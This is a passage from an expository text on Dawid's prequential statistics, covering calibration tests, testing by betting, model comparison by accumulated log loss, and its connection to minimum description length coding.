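The main idea of the proof is simple. A program can calculate both forecasts, so it can pick out in advance the days on which Ann's forecast is at least 0.1 higher than Ben's. If there were infinitely many such days, Ann's average forecast over them would always be at least 0.1 higher than Ben's, but both averages would have to approach the same observed frequency of rain. This is impossible, so there are only finitely many such days. The same argument works for any other gap, and for days when Ben's forecast is higher.

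Dawid suggested treating the values on which calibrated forecasters agree as objective probabilities for that sequence of outcomes. They are objective only relative to some body of information. People who see barometer readings may converge on different probabilities from those who see only past rainfall. With enough information, all the probabilities might be 0 or 1. Dawid added in a 2004 paper that no computable procedure can discover the agreed values from the data, and that for some sequences there may be no computable forecasts that are calibrated. The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence takes, so Ann and Ben could disagree for a million days first.

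This kind of agreement matters more to a forecaster than to someone who wants to learn a parameter. Consider a model in which the chance of heads on toss i is 1/2 + 1/(i + 2), which is 5/6 on the first toss and approaches 1/2. This model and the fair-coin model give probability zero to exactly the same events, so even with endless data, any event that ruled out one would also rule out the other. Dawid argues that we do not need to distinguish between such models, a view he calls Jeffreys's law. This seems right for forecasting, since by the thousandth toss the two models' probabilities differ by only 0.001. But someone who wanted to know whether the chance of heads on the first toss was 1/2 or 5/6 would never find out.

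### Tests for a finite record

Calibration is a property of the long run, so no finite record can strictly violate it. In practice we need to know whether the errors so far are larger than chance would explain. One way is to calculate

Z = Σ(x − p) ÷ √Σp(1 − p).

The numerator is the number of events that happened minus the number the forecaster expected. The denominator is the standard deviation this difference would have if the events occurred with the forecast probabilities. In that case, Z is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, for nearly any joint distribution.

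Suppose that over 100 days a forecaster gives rain a 20% chance on 40 days, a 50% chance on another 40, and an 80% chance on the remaining 20. The expected number of wet days is 8 + 20 + 16 = 44, and the sum of p(1 − p) is 6.4 + 10 + 3.2 = 19.6. If it rains on 55 days, then Z = 11/√19.6 = 2.48. If the forecaster's probabilities were correct, a value at least this far from zero would occur about 1.3% of the time. We can do this calculation without knowing how the forecaster chose the probabilities.

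The approximation is good only when the sum of p(1 − p) is large, and forecasts close to 0 or 1 add very little to it. A thousand forecasts of 1% give a sum of 9.9, about half the sum for the 100 forecasts in the example. Dawid and Vovk therefore suggest choosing a large number in advance and calculating Z when the sum first reaches it.

As with calibration, the result depends on what we check. For the 350,757 coin tosses described earlier, the count of heads gives Z = 0.14 against a forecast of 1/2, which is no evidence of a problem. But someone who gives heads a probability of 1/2 regardless of the starting side must also give a probability of 1/2 to the coin landing on the side it started from. This happened 50.8% of the time, which gives a Z of about 9.5. We can also divide a record into separate sets of trials, using a rule that does not depend on their outcomes, and calculate Z for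 each set. These values are approximately independent, and adding their squares gives a single overall test.

A different test applies to outcomes such as temperatures, which can take any value in a range. Let F(x) be the forecast probability of a value no higher than x. Once we observe the outcome x, we calculate u = F(x). For example, if the forecast is a normal distribution with a mean of 15 degrees and a standard deviation of 2, and the temperature is 17, then u is 0.84.

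If the outcomes are drawn from the forecast distributions, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For example, the chance that u is below 0.3 is the chance that the temperature falls in the lowest 30% of the forecast distribution, which is 30%. This is true whatever happened earlier, so the values of u are also independent. The result is exact for any number of forecasts and any joint distribution, so we can check the forecasts with any standard test of uniformity or independence.

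A plot of the values of u can also show what is wrong with the forecasts. If a forecaster gets the mean right but states a standard deviation half as large as it should be, about 21% of the values will fall below 0.05 and another 21% above 0.95, instead of 5% each. In the example where every number was 4, Ann and Ben both get 0.9997 on the first forecast and 0.977 on all the others, so they both clearly fail, and by the same amount.

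### Betting at the forecaster's odds

We can also test forecasters by betting against them. If Ann says that rain has a 30% chance, she should regard £0.30 as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. A gambler who starts with £1 can buy from her or sell to her any number of tickets at that price, provided he never risks going into debt. If he buys h tickets at price p, his capital changes by h(x − p), where x is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, and a negative h means he sells.

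If the outcomes follow Ann's forecasts, the expected value of each change is zero, so his expected capital remains £1 however he bets. If he stops as soon as he reaches £20, his expected capital is still £1 and his capital is never negative, so his probability of ever reaching £20 is at most 1/20. In general, the probability of ever multiplying the initial capital by c is at most 1/c. This is true for every joint distribution, so the test satisfies the strong principle without approximation.

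Suppose a forecaster always says 1/2 for the coin that alternates between heads and tails. A gambler who suspects the pattern starts with £1 and bets half of his capital on each toss that the coin will land differently from last time. His capital is multiplied by 1.5 when he is right and by 0.5 when he is wrong. After ten correct bets he has £57.67. If the forecasts were good, the probability of his reaching that amount would be at most 1.7%. He would have had £1,024 if he had bet everything each time, but a single mistake would have left him with nothing.

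The gambler is in effect a rival forecaster. Betting half his capital on a change is equivalent to forecasting a change with probability 3/4, since his capital is multiplied by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 if the change happens and by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 if it doesn't. Any strategy that keeps his capital above zero corresponds to a set of rival forecasts, and his capital is the likelihood ratio, meaning the probability his forecasts gave to the data divided by the probability the original forecasts gave to it.

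Dawid's 2004 paper describes betting as in some sense the strongest test available, because a forecaster who withstands every computable betting strategy is also calibrated on every computable set of days. On a short record, though, a particular bet can be less sensitive than Z. Suppose a forecaster says 30% on each of 100 days, and it rains on 40 of them. Z is 2.18, and chance would produce a value that far from zero about 3% of the time. A gambler who bet throughout as though the probability were 40%, the most profitable fixed choice, would have turned £1 into £9.57. Chance would produce a gain that large at most about 10% of the time.

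### Games without a distribution

The tests so far rely on the idea that the outcomes might come from the forecaster's distribution. This assumption is awkward for Dawid, who does not believe that a distribution generates the data. Dawid and Vovk avoid it by treating forecasting as a game. In each round, the forecaster announces a price, a player called Statistician bets at that price, and then everyone sees the outcome. Dawid and Vovk assume nothing about how the forecasts or the outcomes arise.

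Instead of proving that calibration has probability one, they prove that Statistician has a winning strategy. He can bet without ever going into debt so that, whatever happens, either the average forecast error tends to zero or his capital grows without limit. A forecaster whose calibration fails therefore loses an unlimited amount of money at prices he considered fair.

A simple strategy shows how this is possible. Suppose that in each round Statistician buys a number of tickets equal to a small fraction ε of his capital in pounds. His capital K is then multiplied by 1 + ε(x − p). Because ln(1 + t) ≥ t − t² when t is between −1/2 and 1/2, after n rounds

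ln K ≥ ε Σ(x − p) − ε² Σ(x − p)² ≥ ε Σ(x − p) − ε²n.

If the average error is at least 2ε, the right-hand side is at least ε²n. For example, with ε = 0.05, a forecaster whose probabilities are too low by an average of 0.1 over 2,000 days allows Statistician to multiply his capital by at least e⁵, or about 148. Statistician does not know in advance how large the errors will be, or in which direction, but he can divide his initial £1 among many strategies, some buying and some selling, with smaller and smaller values of ε. He will then make a large profit from at least one of them if the errors persist.

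Nobody can violate the weak principle in this framework, because the game contains only forecasts, bets and outcomes. The framework also explains why so many tests satisfy the strong principle. If the outcomes came from the forecaster's distribution, Statistician's capital would remain bounded with probability one, so calibration would also hold with probability one. Because Statistician uses the same strategy whatever the distribution, this conclusion holds for every distribution. Dawid told Vovk and Shafer that an underlying statistical model was just "excess baggage".

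Dawid and Vovk concede that there is "some truth" in the complaint that they have only put known results into another language, and many of their proofs adapt standard ones. But their version shows how few assumptions the results need, and it applies to a weather forecaster who has no joint distribution. Researchers have also used Dawid's framework to define randomness. In *Prequential Randomness*, Vovk and Shen prove that two natural definitions of a random sequence, one based on betting, are equivalent in it.

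### Testing by betting

Shafer (2023), in *Improving Data Analysis by Testing by Betting*, turns the game into a general method of statistical testing. He measures the evidence against a forecaster by the betting score, which is the gambler's final capital divided by his initial capital. The forecasts could come from a statistical model, a neural network or a physical model of the weather.

Shafer contrasts this method with what he calls Cournot's principle, on which standard tests rely. In these tests, we choose an event that has a small probability under the hypothesis, and if it happens, we count that as evidence against the hypothesis. This amounts to making a single bet. If we spend £1 on tickets for an event with a probability of 5%, we end up with either £20 or nothing.

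The main advantage of making a series of bets is that we can decide as we go along whether to continue. Suppose researchers test a true hypothesis at the 5% level after 100 observations and, if they find nothing, collect another 100 and test all 200 together. Their chance of rejecting it in at least one of the two tests is about 8%, and it rises if they keep adding observations and retesting. A gambler can bet his remaining capital on the new observations, and his chance of ever multiplying his initial capital by 20 is still at most 5%, even if he had no plan for when to stop.

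The method needs rules to prevent cheating. Gamblers must report their final capital, not an earlier peak. If they make several series of bets against the same forecaster, they must report the overall result. For example, someone who turns £1 into £20 in one series and loses £1 in another has a score of 10, not 20.

To test a whole model and not just one forecaster, the gambler has to win against every value of the parameter. One approach is to divide the probability that a rival forecaster gave to the data by the highest probability that any parameter value gives them. The gambler's capital against any value is at least this ratio. Suppose a coin alternates for 20 tosses, and the rival gave the first toss a probability of 1/2 and every change a probability of 3/4. The coin model fits best with θ = 1/2, and the ratio is 1.5¹⁹, or about 2,217. This is strong evidence against the model of independent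 tosses with a constant θ, whatever the value of θ.

Dixit and Martin (2024), in *Anytime valid and asymptotically efficient inference driven by predictive recursion*, use this approach with a rival that is a mixture of many distributions, updated after each observation. They describe a recent surge of interest in tests that remain valid whenever the researcher stops collecting data. They credit the idea of multiplying one-step forecasts together to Dawid's 1984 paper and to work by Abraham Wald and Jorma Rissanen.

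### Dawid's own verdict

In a 2022 interview with Vovk and Shafer, Dawid called the prequential principle "rather vague" and said he was as confused about it as when he introduced it. He did not think it affected what anybody did, apart from his two interviewers and perhaps a few others.

The charge of vagueness seems fair. The strong principle often holds only as the data grow, and does not specify how much data is enough. It also allows many tests, which can give conflicting results on the same record, and does not specify which one to use. When the data have no natural order, as with a batch of patients, we have to choose one before making one-step forecasts. Dawid's 2004 paper says that the choice of order makes no difference asymptotically, but it could make a difference with 50 patients.

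His view of its influence may be too modest, because statisticians can use methods that fit the principle without mentioning it. Dawid gave the example of the log-rank test, a standard way to compare how long patients survive under two treatments. The test combines a series of tables as if they were independent, although they are correlated over time. The growing literature on betting is another example.

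A more serious limitation is that the theory covers only forecasts made one step ahead. If we forecast the weather a week ahead every day, we make seven forecasts before we can check the first, and an unexpected cold spell may make all of them wrong. The errors are then correlated even if every forecast is as good as possible, and the argument for calibration no longer works in its simple form. Dawid found that results for such forecasts began to depend on assumptions about the underlying model, which he had hoped to avoid. He agreed that predicting a week ahead was an important problem but said, "I don't know what to do with it".

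## Comparing models by accumulated forecast error

Two models can both pass the tests described so far, especially when there are few observations, so we also need a way to compare them. Dawid adds up the losses from each model's one-step forecasts and prefers the model with the smaller total.

### The procedure

To score a model on a series of observations:

1. Forecast the first observation from the model before using any data.
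2. Observe the outcome and calculate the loss.
3. Update the model by re-estimating its parameters, or by recalculating the posterior, with the new observation included.
4. Forecast the next observation, and repeat until the data run out.
5. Add up the losses.

We then do the same for the other models, using the same observations and scoring rule. The rule can be log loss, squared error or any other penalty that suits the problem. Dawid treats each forecaster as a black box, scoring only its forecasts and not the truth or elegance of the theory behind them.

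In the prequential approach, no observation helps to forecast itself, which removes the main reason why a model's fit overstates its predictive accuracy. Cross-validation has this property too, but its leave-one-out form also uses later observations to forecast earlier ones, whereas each prequential forecast uses only earlier observations. *Prequential Analysis*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NIPS, claims in its abstract that this restriction makes the assessment more reliable, even for data with no natural order.

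### Log loss and the marginal likelihood

With log loss, the total has a simple form. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities all come from one joint distribution P. By the definition of conditional probability, the forecast probability of the observation xᵢ is

P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = P(x₁, …, xᵢ) / P(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).

When we multiply these fractions together for i = 1 to n, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves P(x₁, …, xₙ). Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

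Σ −log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) = −log P(x₁, …, xₙ).

The left-hand side is the total log loss, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the whole sequence. Measured in bits, it is also the length of a message that transmits the data using those probabilities.

Bayesian forecasts come from a joint distribution of this kind. Let π be the prior, and let

m(x₁, …, xᵢ) = ∫ P(x₁, …, xᵢ | θ) π(θ) dθ.

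The marginal likelihood m(x₁, …, xₙ) is the probability of the data averaged over the prior π(θ). The posterior after i observations is P(x₁, …, xᵢ | θ) π(θ) divided by m(x₁, …, xᵢ). Averaging the forecasts for the next observation over this posterior gives m(x₁, …, xᵢ₊₁)/m(x₁, …, xᵢ). When we multiply these fractions together, each denominator cancels the previous numerator, so the total log loss is −log m(x₁, …, xₙ).

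The difference between two Bayesian models' total log losses is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of their marginal likelihoods. This ratio, called the Bayes factor, is the number by which the data multiply the odds on one model against the other. Bayesians who choose the model with the higher marginal likelihood also choose the one with the lower total log loss, whether or not they think of it as a forecaster.

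Dawid stresses that this gives likelihood a meaning "that does not rely on the assuming the truth of any of the models". If one model's total is three bits lower than another's, it gave the data eight times the probability, even if both models are false. Odds on the models, by contrast, make sense only if one of them might be true. The total describes only past forecasts, so to use it as a guide to future ones, we have to assume that whatever made one model forecast better will continue.

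### Ten coin tosses

Suppose a coin lands HHTHHHHTHH, with eight heads and two tails. We compare the fair-coin model, which always forecasts 1/2, with the model in which θ is free and has a uniform prior. The fair-coin model loses one bit per toss, for a total of 10 bits.

The free model forecasts by Laplace's rule, which gives the ten outcomes the probabilities

1/2, 2/3, 1/4, 3/5, 4/6, 5/7, 6/8, 2/9, 7/10 and 8/11.

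Their product is 1/495, so the total loss is 8.95 bits. The first tail adds two bits to the loss of Laplace's rule, leaving it 0.58 bits higher than the other model's after three tosses. The run of heads more than makes up the difference, and the rule's final loss is 1.05 bits lower.

The Bayes factor is 1,024/495, or 2.07. If we thought the two models equally likely at first, we should now give the free model a probability of 67%. This evidence is appropriately weak, since a fair coin produces a split at least this uneven in about 11% of runs of ten tosses.

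Laplace's rule gives a sequence with six heads and four tails a probability of 1/2,310, which is a log loss of 11.17 bits. That is 1.17 bits more than the fair-coin model loses. Over ten tosses, Laplace's rule has the smaller loss only if there are at least eight heads or at least eight tails.

### The price of a parameter

The free model always fits at least as well as the fair coin if we choose θ in hindsight. With eight heads, the best fit is θ = 0.8, which gives a loss of 7.22 bits. With six, it is θ = 0.6, which gives 9.71 bits. Both losses are below the fair coin's 10 bits. Laplace's rule loses 1.73 and 1.46 bits more than these best fits, because it has to estimate θ from the earlier tosses as it forecasts. This extra loss acts as a penalty on the free parameter, even though the score contains no explicit penalty term.

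Grünwald and de Rooij, in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, derive the size of the penalty from the errors in the estimates. If the true probability of heads is q and the forecast p is close to it, the expected excess log loss is about (p − q)²/[2q(1 − q)], using natural logarithms. After i tosses, the expected squared error of the estimate is about q(1 − q)/i. The expected excess on the next toss is therefore about 1/(2i), whatever q is. Adding this up over n tosses gives

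½(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ ½ ln n,

apart from a constant.

Each parameter in a model normally adds a penalty of about half of log n, so k parameters add about (k/2) log n. The penalty per parameter is about 1.7 bits for ten observations, 5.0 for a thousand and 10.0 for a million. Each doubling of the data adds only half a bit per parameter, so much of the penalty builds up early. A simple model can therefore keep a lower accumulated error for some time after a more complex one has begun to forecast better.

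The benefit of a useful parameter grows much faster, in proportion to n. If 60% of tosses are heads, Laplace's rule does worse than the fair coin by 1.17 bits after ten tosses and by 0.13 bits after 100, but better by 24.4 bits after 1,000. Real coins land on their starting side about 50.8% of the time, and a parameter for that tendency would take about 35,000 tosses on average to start lowering the accumulated error. Over the 350,757 tosses described earlier, it would lower the error by about 56 bits.

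The formula is an approximation. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives a more exact version for Bayesian models, which adds a constant that depends on the prior and on how precisely the data determine the parameter. With few observations, this constant can matter as much as the logarithmic term. The approximation is unreliable unless there are many more observations than parameters.

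### Efficiency

Dawid defines prequential efficiency to show that even a cleverer forecaster generally cannot avoid the penalty. A forecasting system is efficient for a model if, against any rival system, its total log loss minus the rival's stays below some finite bound as the data grow. This must hold with probability one when the data come from the model, for almost every value of θ.

The word "almost" allows for exceptions such as isolated points. The fair-coin forecaster does better than Laplace's rule by a growing margin if θ is exactly 1/2, but worse by a growing margin at every other value of θ.

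The earlier argument about betting proves that Bayesian forecasts are efficient if the prior density is positive everywhere. Suppose a gambler starts with £1, follows the rival's forecasts and bets at the Bayesian's odds. The logarithm of his capital is then the amount by which the Bayesian is behind the rival. If the outcomes come from the Bayesian's joint distribution, the gambler's capital stays bounded with probability one. Because that distribution is an average over θ, his capital must also stay bounded with probability one under almost every θ.

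According to Dawid, plug-in forecasts are also efficient if the estimator has the smallest possible variance in large samples. In *On efficient probability forecasting systems*, Skouras and Dawid study such forecasts as tools for checking and choosing models. In *On efficient point prediction systems* (1998), they define efficiency for single-number forecasts by the long-run sum of squared errors, without requiring the observations to be independent.

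For almost every θ, any two efficient systems for the same model differ by a bounded amount. If the model is true, the choice between them therefore matters less as the evidence against its rivals grows.

### When the total finds the true model

Choosing the Bayesian model with the lowest total log loss is selection-consistent under fairly broad conditions. The list of candidates must be finite and include the true model, each prior density must be positive everywhere, and an infinite sequence of data must be enough to tell the models' joint distributions apart with certainty. Then, for almost every value of its parameters, the true model has the lowest total loss from some point on, with probability one.

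If the coin is fair, the free model accumulates about half of log n more loss than the fair-coin model over n tosses. The method therefore favours the smaller of two nested models when both are true. If θ is 0.6, the fair-coin model loses an average of 0.029 bits more per toss than the true probabilities would, and the total soon exceeds the free model's penalty.

Dawid and Musio extend this result to other proper scoring rules in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* (2015). The extension requires the wrong model's expected disadvantage to grow without limit, and faster than the chance fluctuations in the difference between the totals. Typically the disadvantage grows in proportion to n and the fluctuations roughly as √n, so the wrong model eventually has the worse total.

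The method can fail when the models become too similar. If the chance of heads on toss i is 1/2 + 1/(i + 2), as in an earlier example, the true model's expected lead over the fair-coin model never exceeds about 1.2 bits.

If no candidate is true and the observations are independent draws from one distribution, each model's total depends mainly on its best parameter value. Dawid and Musio report that the model whose best value has the lower expected log loss gains a lead that grows in proportion to n. The total therefore selects the model closest to the truth, as measured by log loss.

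### Trouble with plug-in forecasts

A forecaster who plugs in the ordinary maximum likelihood estimate has an infinite loss by the third toss of HHTHHHHTHH. Accurate later forecasts cannot make up for it, even if the model is true.

One solution is to add imaginary data, as Laplace's rule does. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* recommends adding half a head and half a tail, which gives the same forecasts as a Bayesian model with a different prior, named after Harold Jeffreys. Its accumulated error on the ten tosses is 9.26 bits, slightly more than that of Laplace's rule. Another solution is to forecast 1/2 until both a head and a tail have appeared, and then use the plug-in estimate. This gives an accumulated error of 8.17 bits, the lowest so far.

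Plug-in forecasts have a less obvious problem when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives each measurement a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, but the actual variance is v. After i measurements, their average has an expected squared error of v/i, so using it instead of the true mean to forecast the next measurement adds v/(2i) to the expected loss. Over n measurements, this penalty adds up to about (v/2) ln n. If v = 3, that is three times the (1/2) ln n expected when the model's variance is correct.

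A Bayesian with a flat prior forecasts the same mean but a variance of 1 + 1/i. The wider distribution directly adds ½ ln(1 + 1/i) to the loss, but it also reduces the loss from errors by just enough to cancel the effect of v. From the second measurement to the nth, the penalty adds up to exactly ½ ln n.

Grünwald and de Rooij prove that, for many one-parameter models, the plug-in penalty is half of ln n times the ratio of the actual variance to the variance under the best distribution in the model. This can bias a comparison between models that don't overlap, because at most one of them is true. For example, with a mean of 4, the Poisson variance is 4 and the geometric variance is 20. If the Poisson model is true, its penalty over 1,000 counts is 5 bits, while the geometric model's is only 1 bit. The geometric model still loses in the long run, but in experiments with these two families,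 the error rate fell more slowly with plug-in scores than with Bayesian ones.

Changing the estimator does not solve this problem. In *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010) prove that the penalty can exceed half of ln n for every plug-in method that uses a distribution from the model. Coins are an exception because the model already includes every constant chance of heads. But moving each forecast slightly outside the model restores the usual penalty, and the modified forecast is about as easy to calculate as the original.

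### The order of the data

*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) points out that a data set may have no order. If we have to invent one, our choice could affect which model scores best.

The forecaster who says 1/2 until both sides have appeared accumulates a loss of 8.17 bits on HHTHHHHTHH, which beats the fair coin. On HHHHHHHHTT, it forecasts 1/2 for the first nine tosses and then gives the last tail a probability of 1/9, for a total loss of 12.17 bits. It loses to the fair coin on this sequence, although both sequences have eight heads and two tails.

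Laplace's rule has a total log loss of 8.95 bits in both orders, because its joint distribution is exchangeable and the total depends only on the joint probability of the data. The objection therefore does not apply under log loss to Bayesian models that treat the data as exchangeable.

Under scoring rules other than log loss, the total score for the same forecasting method can depend on the order of the data. Laplace's rule has a total log loss of 3.58 bits for both HHT and HTH, but its total squared error is 0.924 for HHT and 0.944 for HTH. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that, within a broad class of Bayesian scores, only log loss gives a total that never depends on the order.

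They also show how to describe that total without mentioning order. For each k from 0 to n − 1, we take the average loss from forecasting one observation using k others, over all the ways of choosing the observation and the k others. These n averages add up to minus the log marginal likelihood. The total measures how well a model forecasts at every stage of learning, from no data to all but one observation.

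For other scores, we can average the total over several random orders. Kontkanen, Silander and colleagues (1999) tested this in *On Supervised Selection of Bayesian Networks*, using 18 data sets to forecast a category from other variables. Each candidate model used a different subset of those variables. The researchers chose a model using half of a sample from each data set, measured its accuracy on the other half, and repeated this 50 times. Averaging the sequential score over ten orders worked better than using one order. It gave the best results of all the methods they reported, on both the number of wrong categories and log loss.

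In the same experiments, choosing by marginal likelihood led to more classification errors than keeping all the variables. The marginal likelihood also counts losses from forecasting the other variables, which nobody needed to forecast, while the sequential score counted only forecasts of the category. The marginal likelihood has the advantage of not depending on order, but that is of little use if it scores the wrong forecasts.

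Grünwald and de Rooij mention another proposal, by Rissanen, to use whichever order of the data gives a model its lowest total error. This removes the arbitrary choice, but finding the best order requires knowing the outcomes, so nobody could have made those forecasts in advance. None of this is a problem when the data arrive over time. Someone forecasting tomorrow's temperature has to use the past, so a good score should depend on the order.

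### The choice of prior

A Bayesian model's total also depends on its prior, sometimes heavily. Suppose measurements have variance 1 and an unknown mean, and the prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The forecast for the first measurement then has variance 1 + s². If that measurement is close to 0, raising s from 10 to 100 adds 3.3 bits to the loss, because it spreads the forecast over a range ten times as wide. After that, the two priors lead to almost identical forecasts. For any finite set of data, a large enough s gives the model a higher total loss than a model with the mean fixed at 0, which is the source of Lindley's paradox.

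Fong and Holmes simulated 100 measurements from a straight line with intercept 1, slope 0.5 and noise variance 1. They compared a constant, a line and a parabola, using three different prior variances for the coefficients other than the intercept. The total log losses, in natural units, were:

| Prior variance | Constant | Line | Parabola |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 158.8 | 155.6 | 156.1 |
| 1 | 158.8 | 156.3 | 157.8 |
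| 10,000 | 158.8 | 160.8 | 166.9 |

The line wins with the first two priors, but the constant wins with the vaguest one.

A defender of the method can reply that the prior is part of the forecasting system. Someone who uses a prior variance of 10,000 does make poor early forecasts, and the score should count them if we want to compare complete systems. But people often choose a vague prior to avoid influencing the result, and they want to know whether the line is a better model than the constant. For them, the table gives the wrong answer for a reason that has little to do with either model.

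Fong and Holmes suggest using part of the data only for training, scoring the forecasts of the rest, and averaging the scores over many choices of training data. With a tenth of the data for training and the vaguest prior, the losses become 153.8 for the constant, 150.9 for the line and 152.3 for the parabola, after rescaling to 100 measurements. The line now has the lowest loss with all three priors.

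This also removes much of the penalty on extra parameters, because the forecaster makes the largest errors early. If we train on m of the n observations, the remaining penalty is about ½ ln(n/m) per parameter. If m is a fixed share of n, the penalty stops growing as n increases, and the method is no longer selection-consistent. One default that Fong and Holmes suggest avoids this by training on a tenth of the data or ten observations per parameter, whichever is fewer.

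### Priors that do not add up to one

The problem is worse with an improper prior, whose density integrates to infinity. For example, a flat prior for a mean gives every number the same density c. No value of c makes the density integrate to one, so c is arbitrary. It cancels out of the posterior, so the prior is often harmless for estimation. But the marginal likelihood is proportional to c. If we compare the model with one whose mean is fixed at 0, doubling c doubles the Bayes factor even though the data are the same, so the Bayes factor is undefined.

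Dawid and Musio propose replacing log loss with a scoring rule that ignores c. Their main example is the Hyvärinen score. If q is the forecast density and x is the outcome, the score is

S = 2(ln q)″(x) + [(ln q)′(x)]²,

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to x. Multiplying q by c adds a constant to ln q, which disappears when we take derivatives. For a normal forecast with mean μ and variance σ², the score is

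S = [(x − μ)² − 2σ²]/σ⁴.

This rule rewards honest forecasts. If the forecast mean is right and the true variance is v, a forecast variance of σ² gives an expected score of v/σ⁴ − 2/σ², which is smallest when σ² = v.

Dawid and Musio first apply the rule to all the data at once, as a single outcome with many components. They consider linear models with a known noise variance σ² and flat priors for the p coefficients. The model with the lowest score is then the one that minimises R/σ² + 2p, where R is the sum of squared errors after fitting. This is Akaike's criterion, which is not selection-consistent.

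For example, one model might fix the mean at 0 while the other leaves it free, with a noise variance of 1 in both. The method chooses the free model whenever n times the square of the sample mean exceeds 2, where n is the number of observations. If the true mean is 0, this happens 15.7% of the time, however large n is.

To restore consistency, Dawid and Musio return to scoring one forecast at a time. With a flat prior, the free model's forecast for measurement i has variance i/(i − 1). If the true mean is 0, its expected score is −(1 − 1/i), compared with −1 for the fixed model. The free model falls behind by 1/i on average at each step, which adds up to about ln n. If the true mean is a nonzero θ, the fixed model falls behind by about θ² at each step, so it eventually loses. When the variance is unknown, Dawid and Musio find the same logarithmic penalty for extra coefficients, though they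 describe that analysis as "indicative, rather than fully rigorous".

With log loss, scoring the data all at once gives the same total as scoring them in sequence, because of the chain rule. The Hyvärinen score has no such rule, so the two totals can differ. The free model's expected disadvantage is only 1 when the data are scored all at once, which chance can easily outweigh at any sample size, but its disadvantage keeps growing when they are scored in sequence.

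The remedy has several drawbacks. The sequential score depends on the order of the data, as Fong and Holmes point out, whereas Bayesian log loss does not when the data are exchangeable. A model with p coefficients and flat priors can't make a forecast until p observations are available, so a fair comparison needs a special rule for the start. A simpler model that is slightly wrong can also keep getting the better score if the errors in its means shrink fast enough. The Hyvärinen score uses derivatives, so in this form it doesn't work for coin tosses. Many other scoring rules also ignore c, and Dawid and Musio found no clear theoretical reason to prefer one of them.

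## Accumulated forecast error as a code length

In 1984, the year Dawid set out the prequential approach, Jorma Rissanen arrived at the same total by studying data compression. He had proposed in 1978 that we choose the model that lets us describe the data in the fewest bits, an idea now known as the minimum description length principle. Any regularity in the data helps shorten the description. A one-line program can print "0001" 2,500 times, but a record of 10,000 fair coin tosses almost certainly cannot be shortened.

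Rissanen's *Universal Coding, Information, Prediction, and Estimation* (1984) connected codes with prediction and estimation. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, he and Dawid independently discovered the penalty of ½ log n per parameter for plug-in forecasts. Rissanen also shared Dawid's view of truth, refusing to make "the false assumption" that some distribution had generated the data. He wanted only to learn useful properties from the data.

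### Why a forecast is a code

A code gives each possible message a string of 0s and 1s. If we send several messages in a row, the receiver needs to know where each string ends. A prefix code ensures this by never using one string as the beginning of another. For example, we could use 0 for a, 10 for b and 11 for c. If we used 01 for c instead, the string 010 could mean either ab or ca.

Let L(x) be the length of the string for message x. Kraft's inequality states that every prefix code satisfies

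Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1.

In the example, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1. To see why the inequality holds, suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly and write down 0 or 1 each time. The chance that the result begins with a particular string of length L is 2^(−L). At most one string in the code can begin the result, so these chances add up to at most one.

Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality are the codeword lengths of some prefix code. We can therefore turn any probability distribution P into a code by giving each x a codeword of length −log₂ P(x), rounded up to a whole number. A forecaster's one-step probabilities multiply to give a probability for the whole sequence, so every forecaster has a code whose length is the total log loss, rounded up once at the end. Laplace's rule gives the sequence HHTHHHHTHH a probability of 1/495, which is a log loss of 8.95 bits, so its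 code needs nine bits, while the fair-coin forecaster's code needs ten.

Kraft's inequality also implies that a code fixed in advance is unlikely to save many bits by luck. If the tosses come from a fair coin, the probability that the code saves at least k bits is at most 2^(−k). This is equivalent to the earlier limit on a gambler's winnings, because each bit saved corresponds to doubling the gambler's capital.

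The sender and receiver must agree on the code in advance because the receiver needs it to read the message. The analyst who wrote a forecasting rule after seeing ten tosses would therefore also have to send the receiver which of the 1,024 possible rules it was. That takes ten bits, so the full message is slightly longer than one that lists the tosses directly.

### Sending the parameter

Rissanen's early work used two-part codes, in which the sender describes a parameter value and then the data, using the probabilities for that value. The total length is

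L(θ) − log₂ P(data | θ).

A complicated model takes longer to describe but may shorten the description of the data. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) points out that a continuous parameter has to be rounded to finite precision. For n coin tosses, a rounding error of δ adds about nδ²/[2θ(1 − θ)] to the log loss in natural units, so a precision much finer than 1/√n gains little. Specifying one of the remaining values, of which there are about √n, takes about ½ log₂ n bits, which is the familiar penalty for a parameter.

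However, the length also depends on the code we choose for the parameter, since a value with a short description in one code may have a long one in another. Two-part codes can also be wasteful. Suppose the sender of the ten tosses specifies θ as one of the eleven values 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1, which takes 3.46 bits. The best value is 0.8, under which the tosses take another 7.22 bits, for a total of 10.68.

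The code wastes bits because it reserves strings for sequences with other numbers of heads, even though the receiver can already infer from the best-fitting value that there were eight. Only 45 sequences have exactly eight heads, so specifying one of them takes 5.49 bits. Adding the 3.46 bits needed to send the best-fitting value gives 8.95 bits, exactly the log loss of Laplace's rule, since 11 × 45 = 495.

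### Retraining instead of sending

A prequential code does not include a description of the parameter. Suppose Alice has photographs labelled with what they show, and Bob has the same photographs without the labels. They want to use a neural network, a model whose parameters, called weights, can number in the millions. They agree beforehand on the network's design, starting weights and training procedure, including any random numbers it uses.

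Alice encodes the first few labels using the untrained network's forecasts. Bob decodes them, and both train their copies of the network on those labels. Alice then encodes the next few labels using the updated network's forecasts, and they repeat this until Bob has every label. He can then train the same final network as Alice without receiving any weights from her.

The regret of the code is its total length minus the code length of the same labels under the final fitted model:

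regret = L(prequential) − L(final).

The extra code length comes from not having the final model from the start. For the ten tosses, Laplace's rule needed 1.73 bits more than the best fit.

### Networks with millions of parameters

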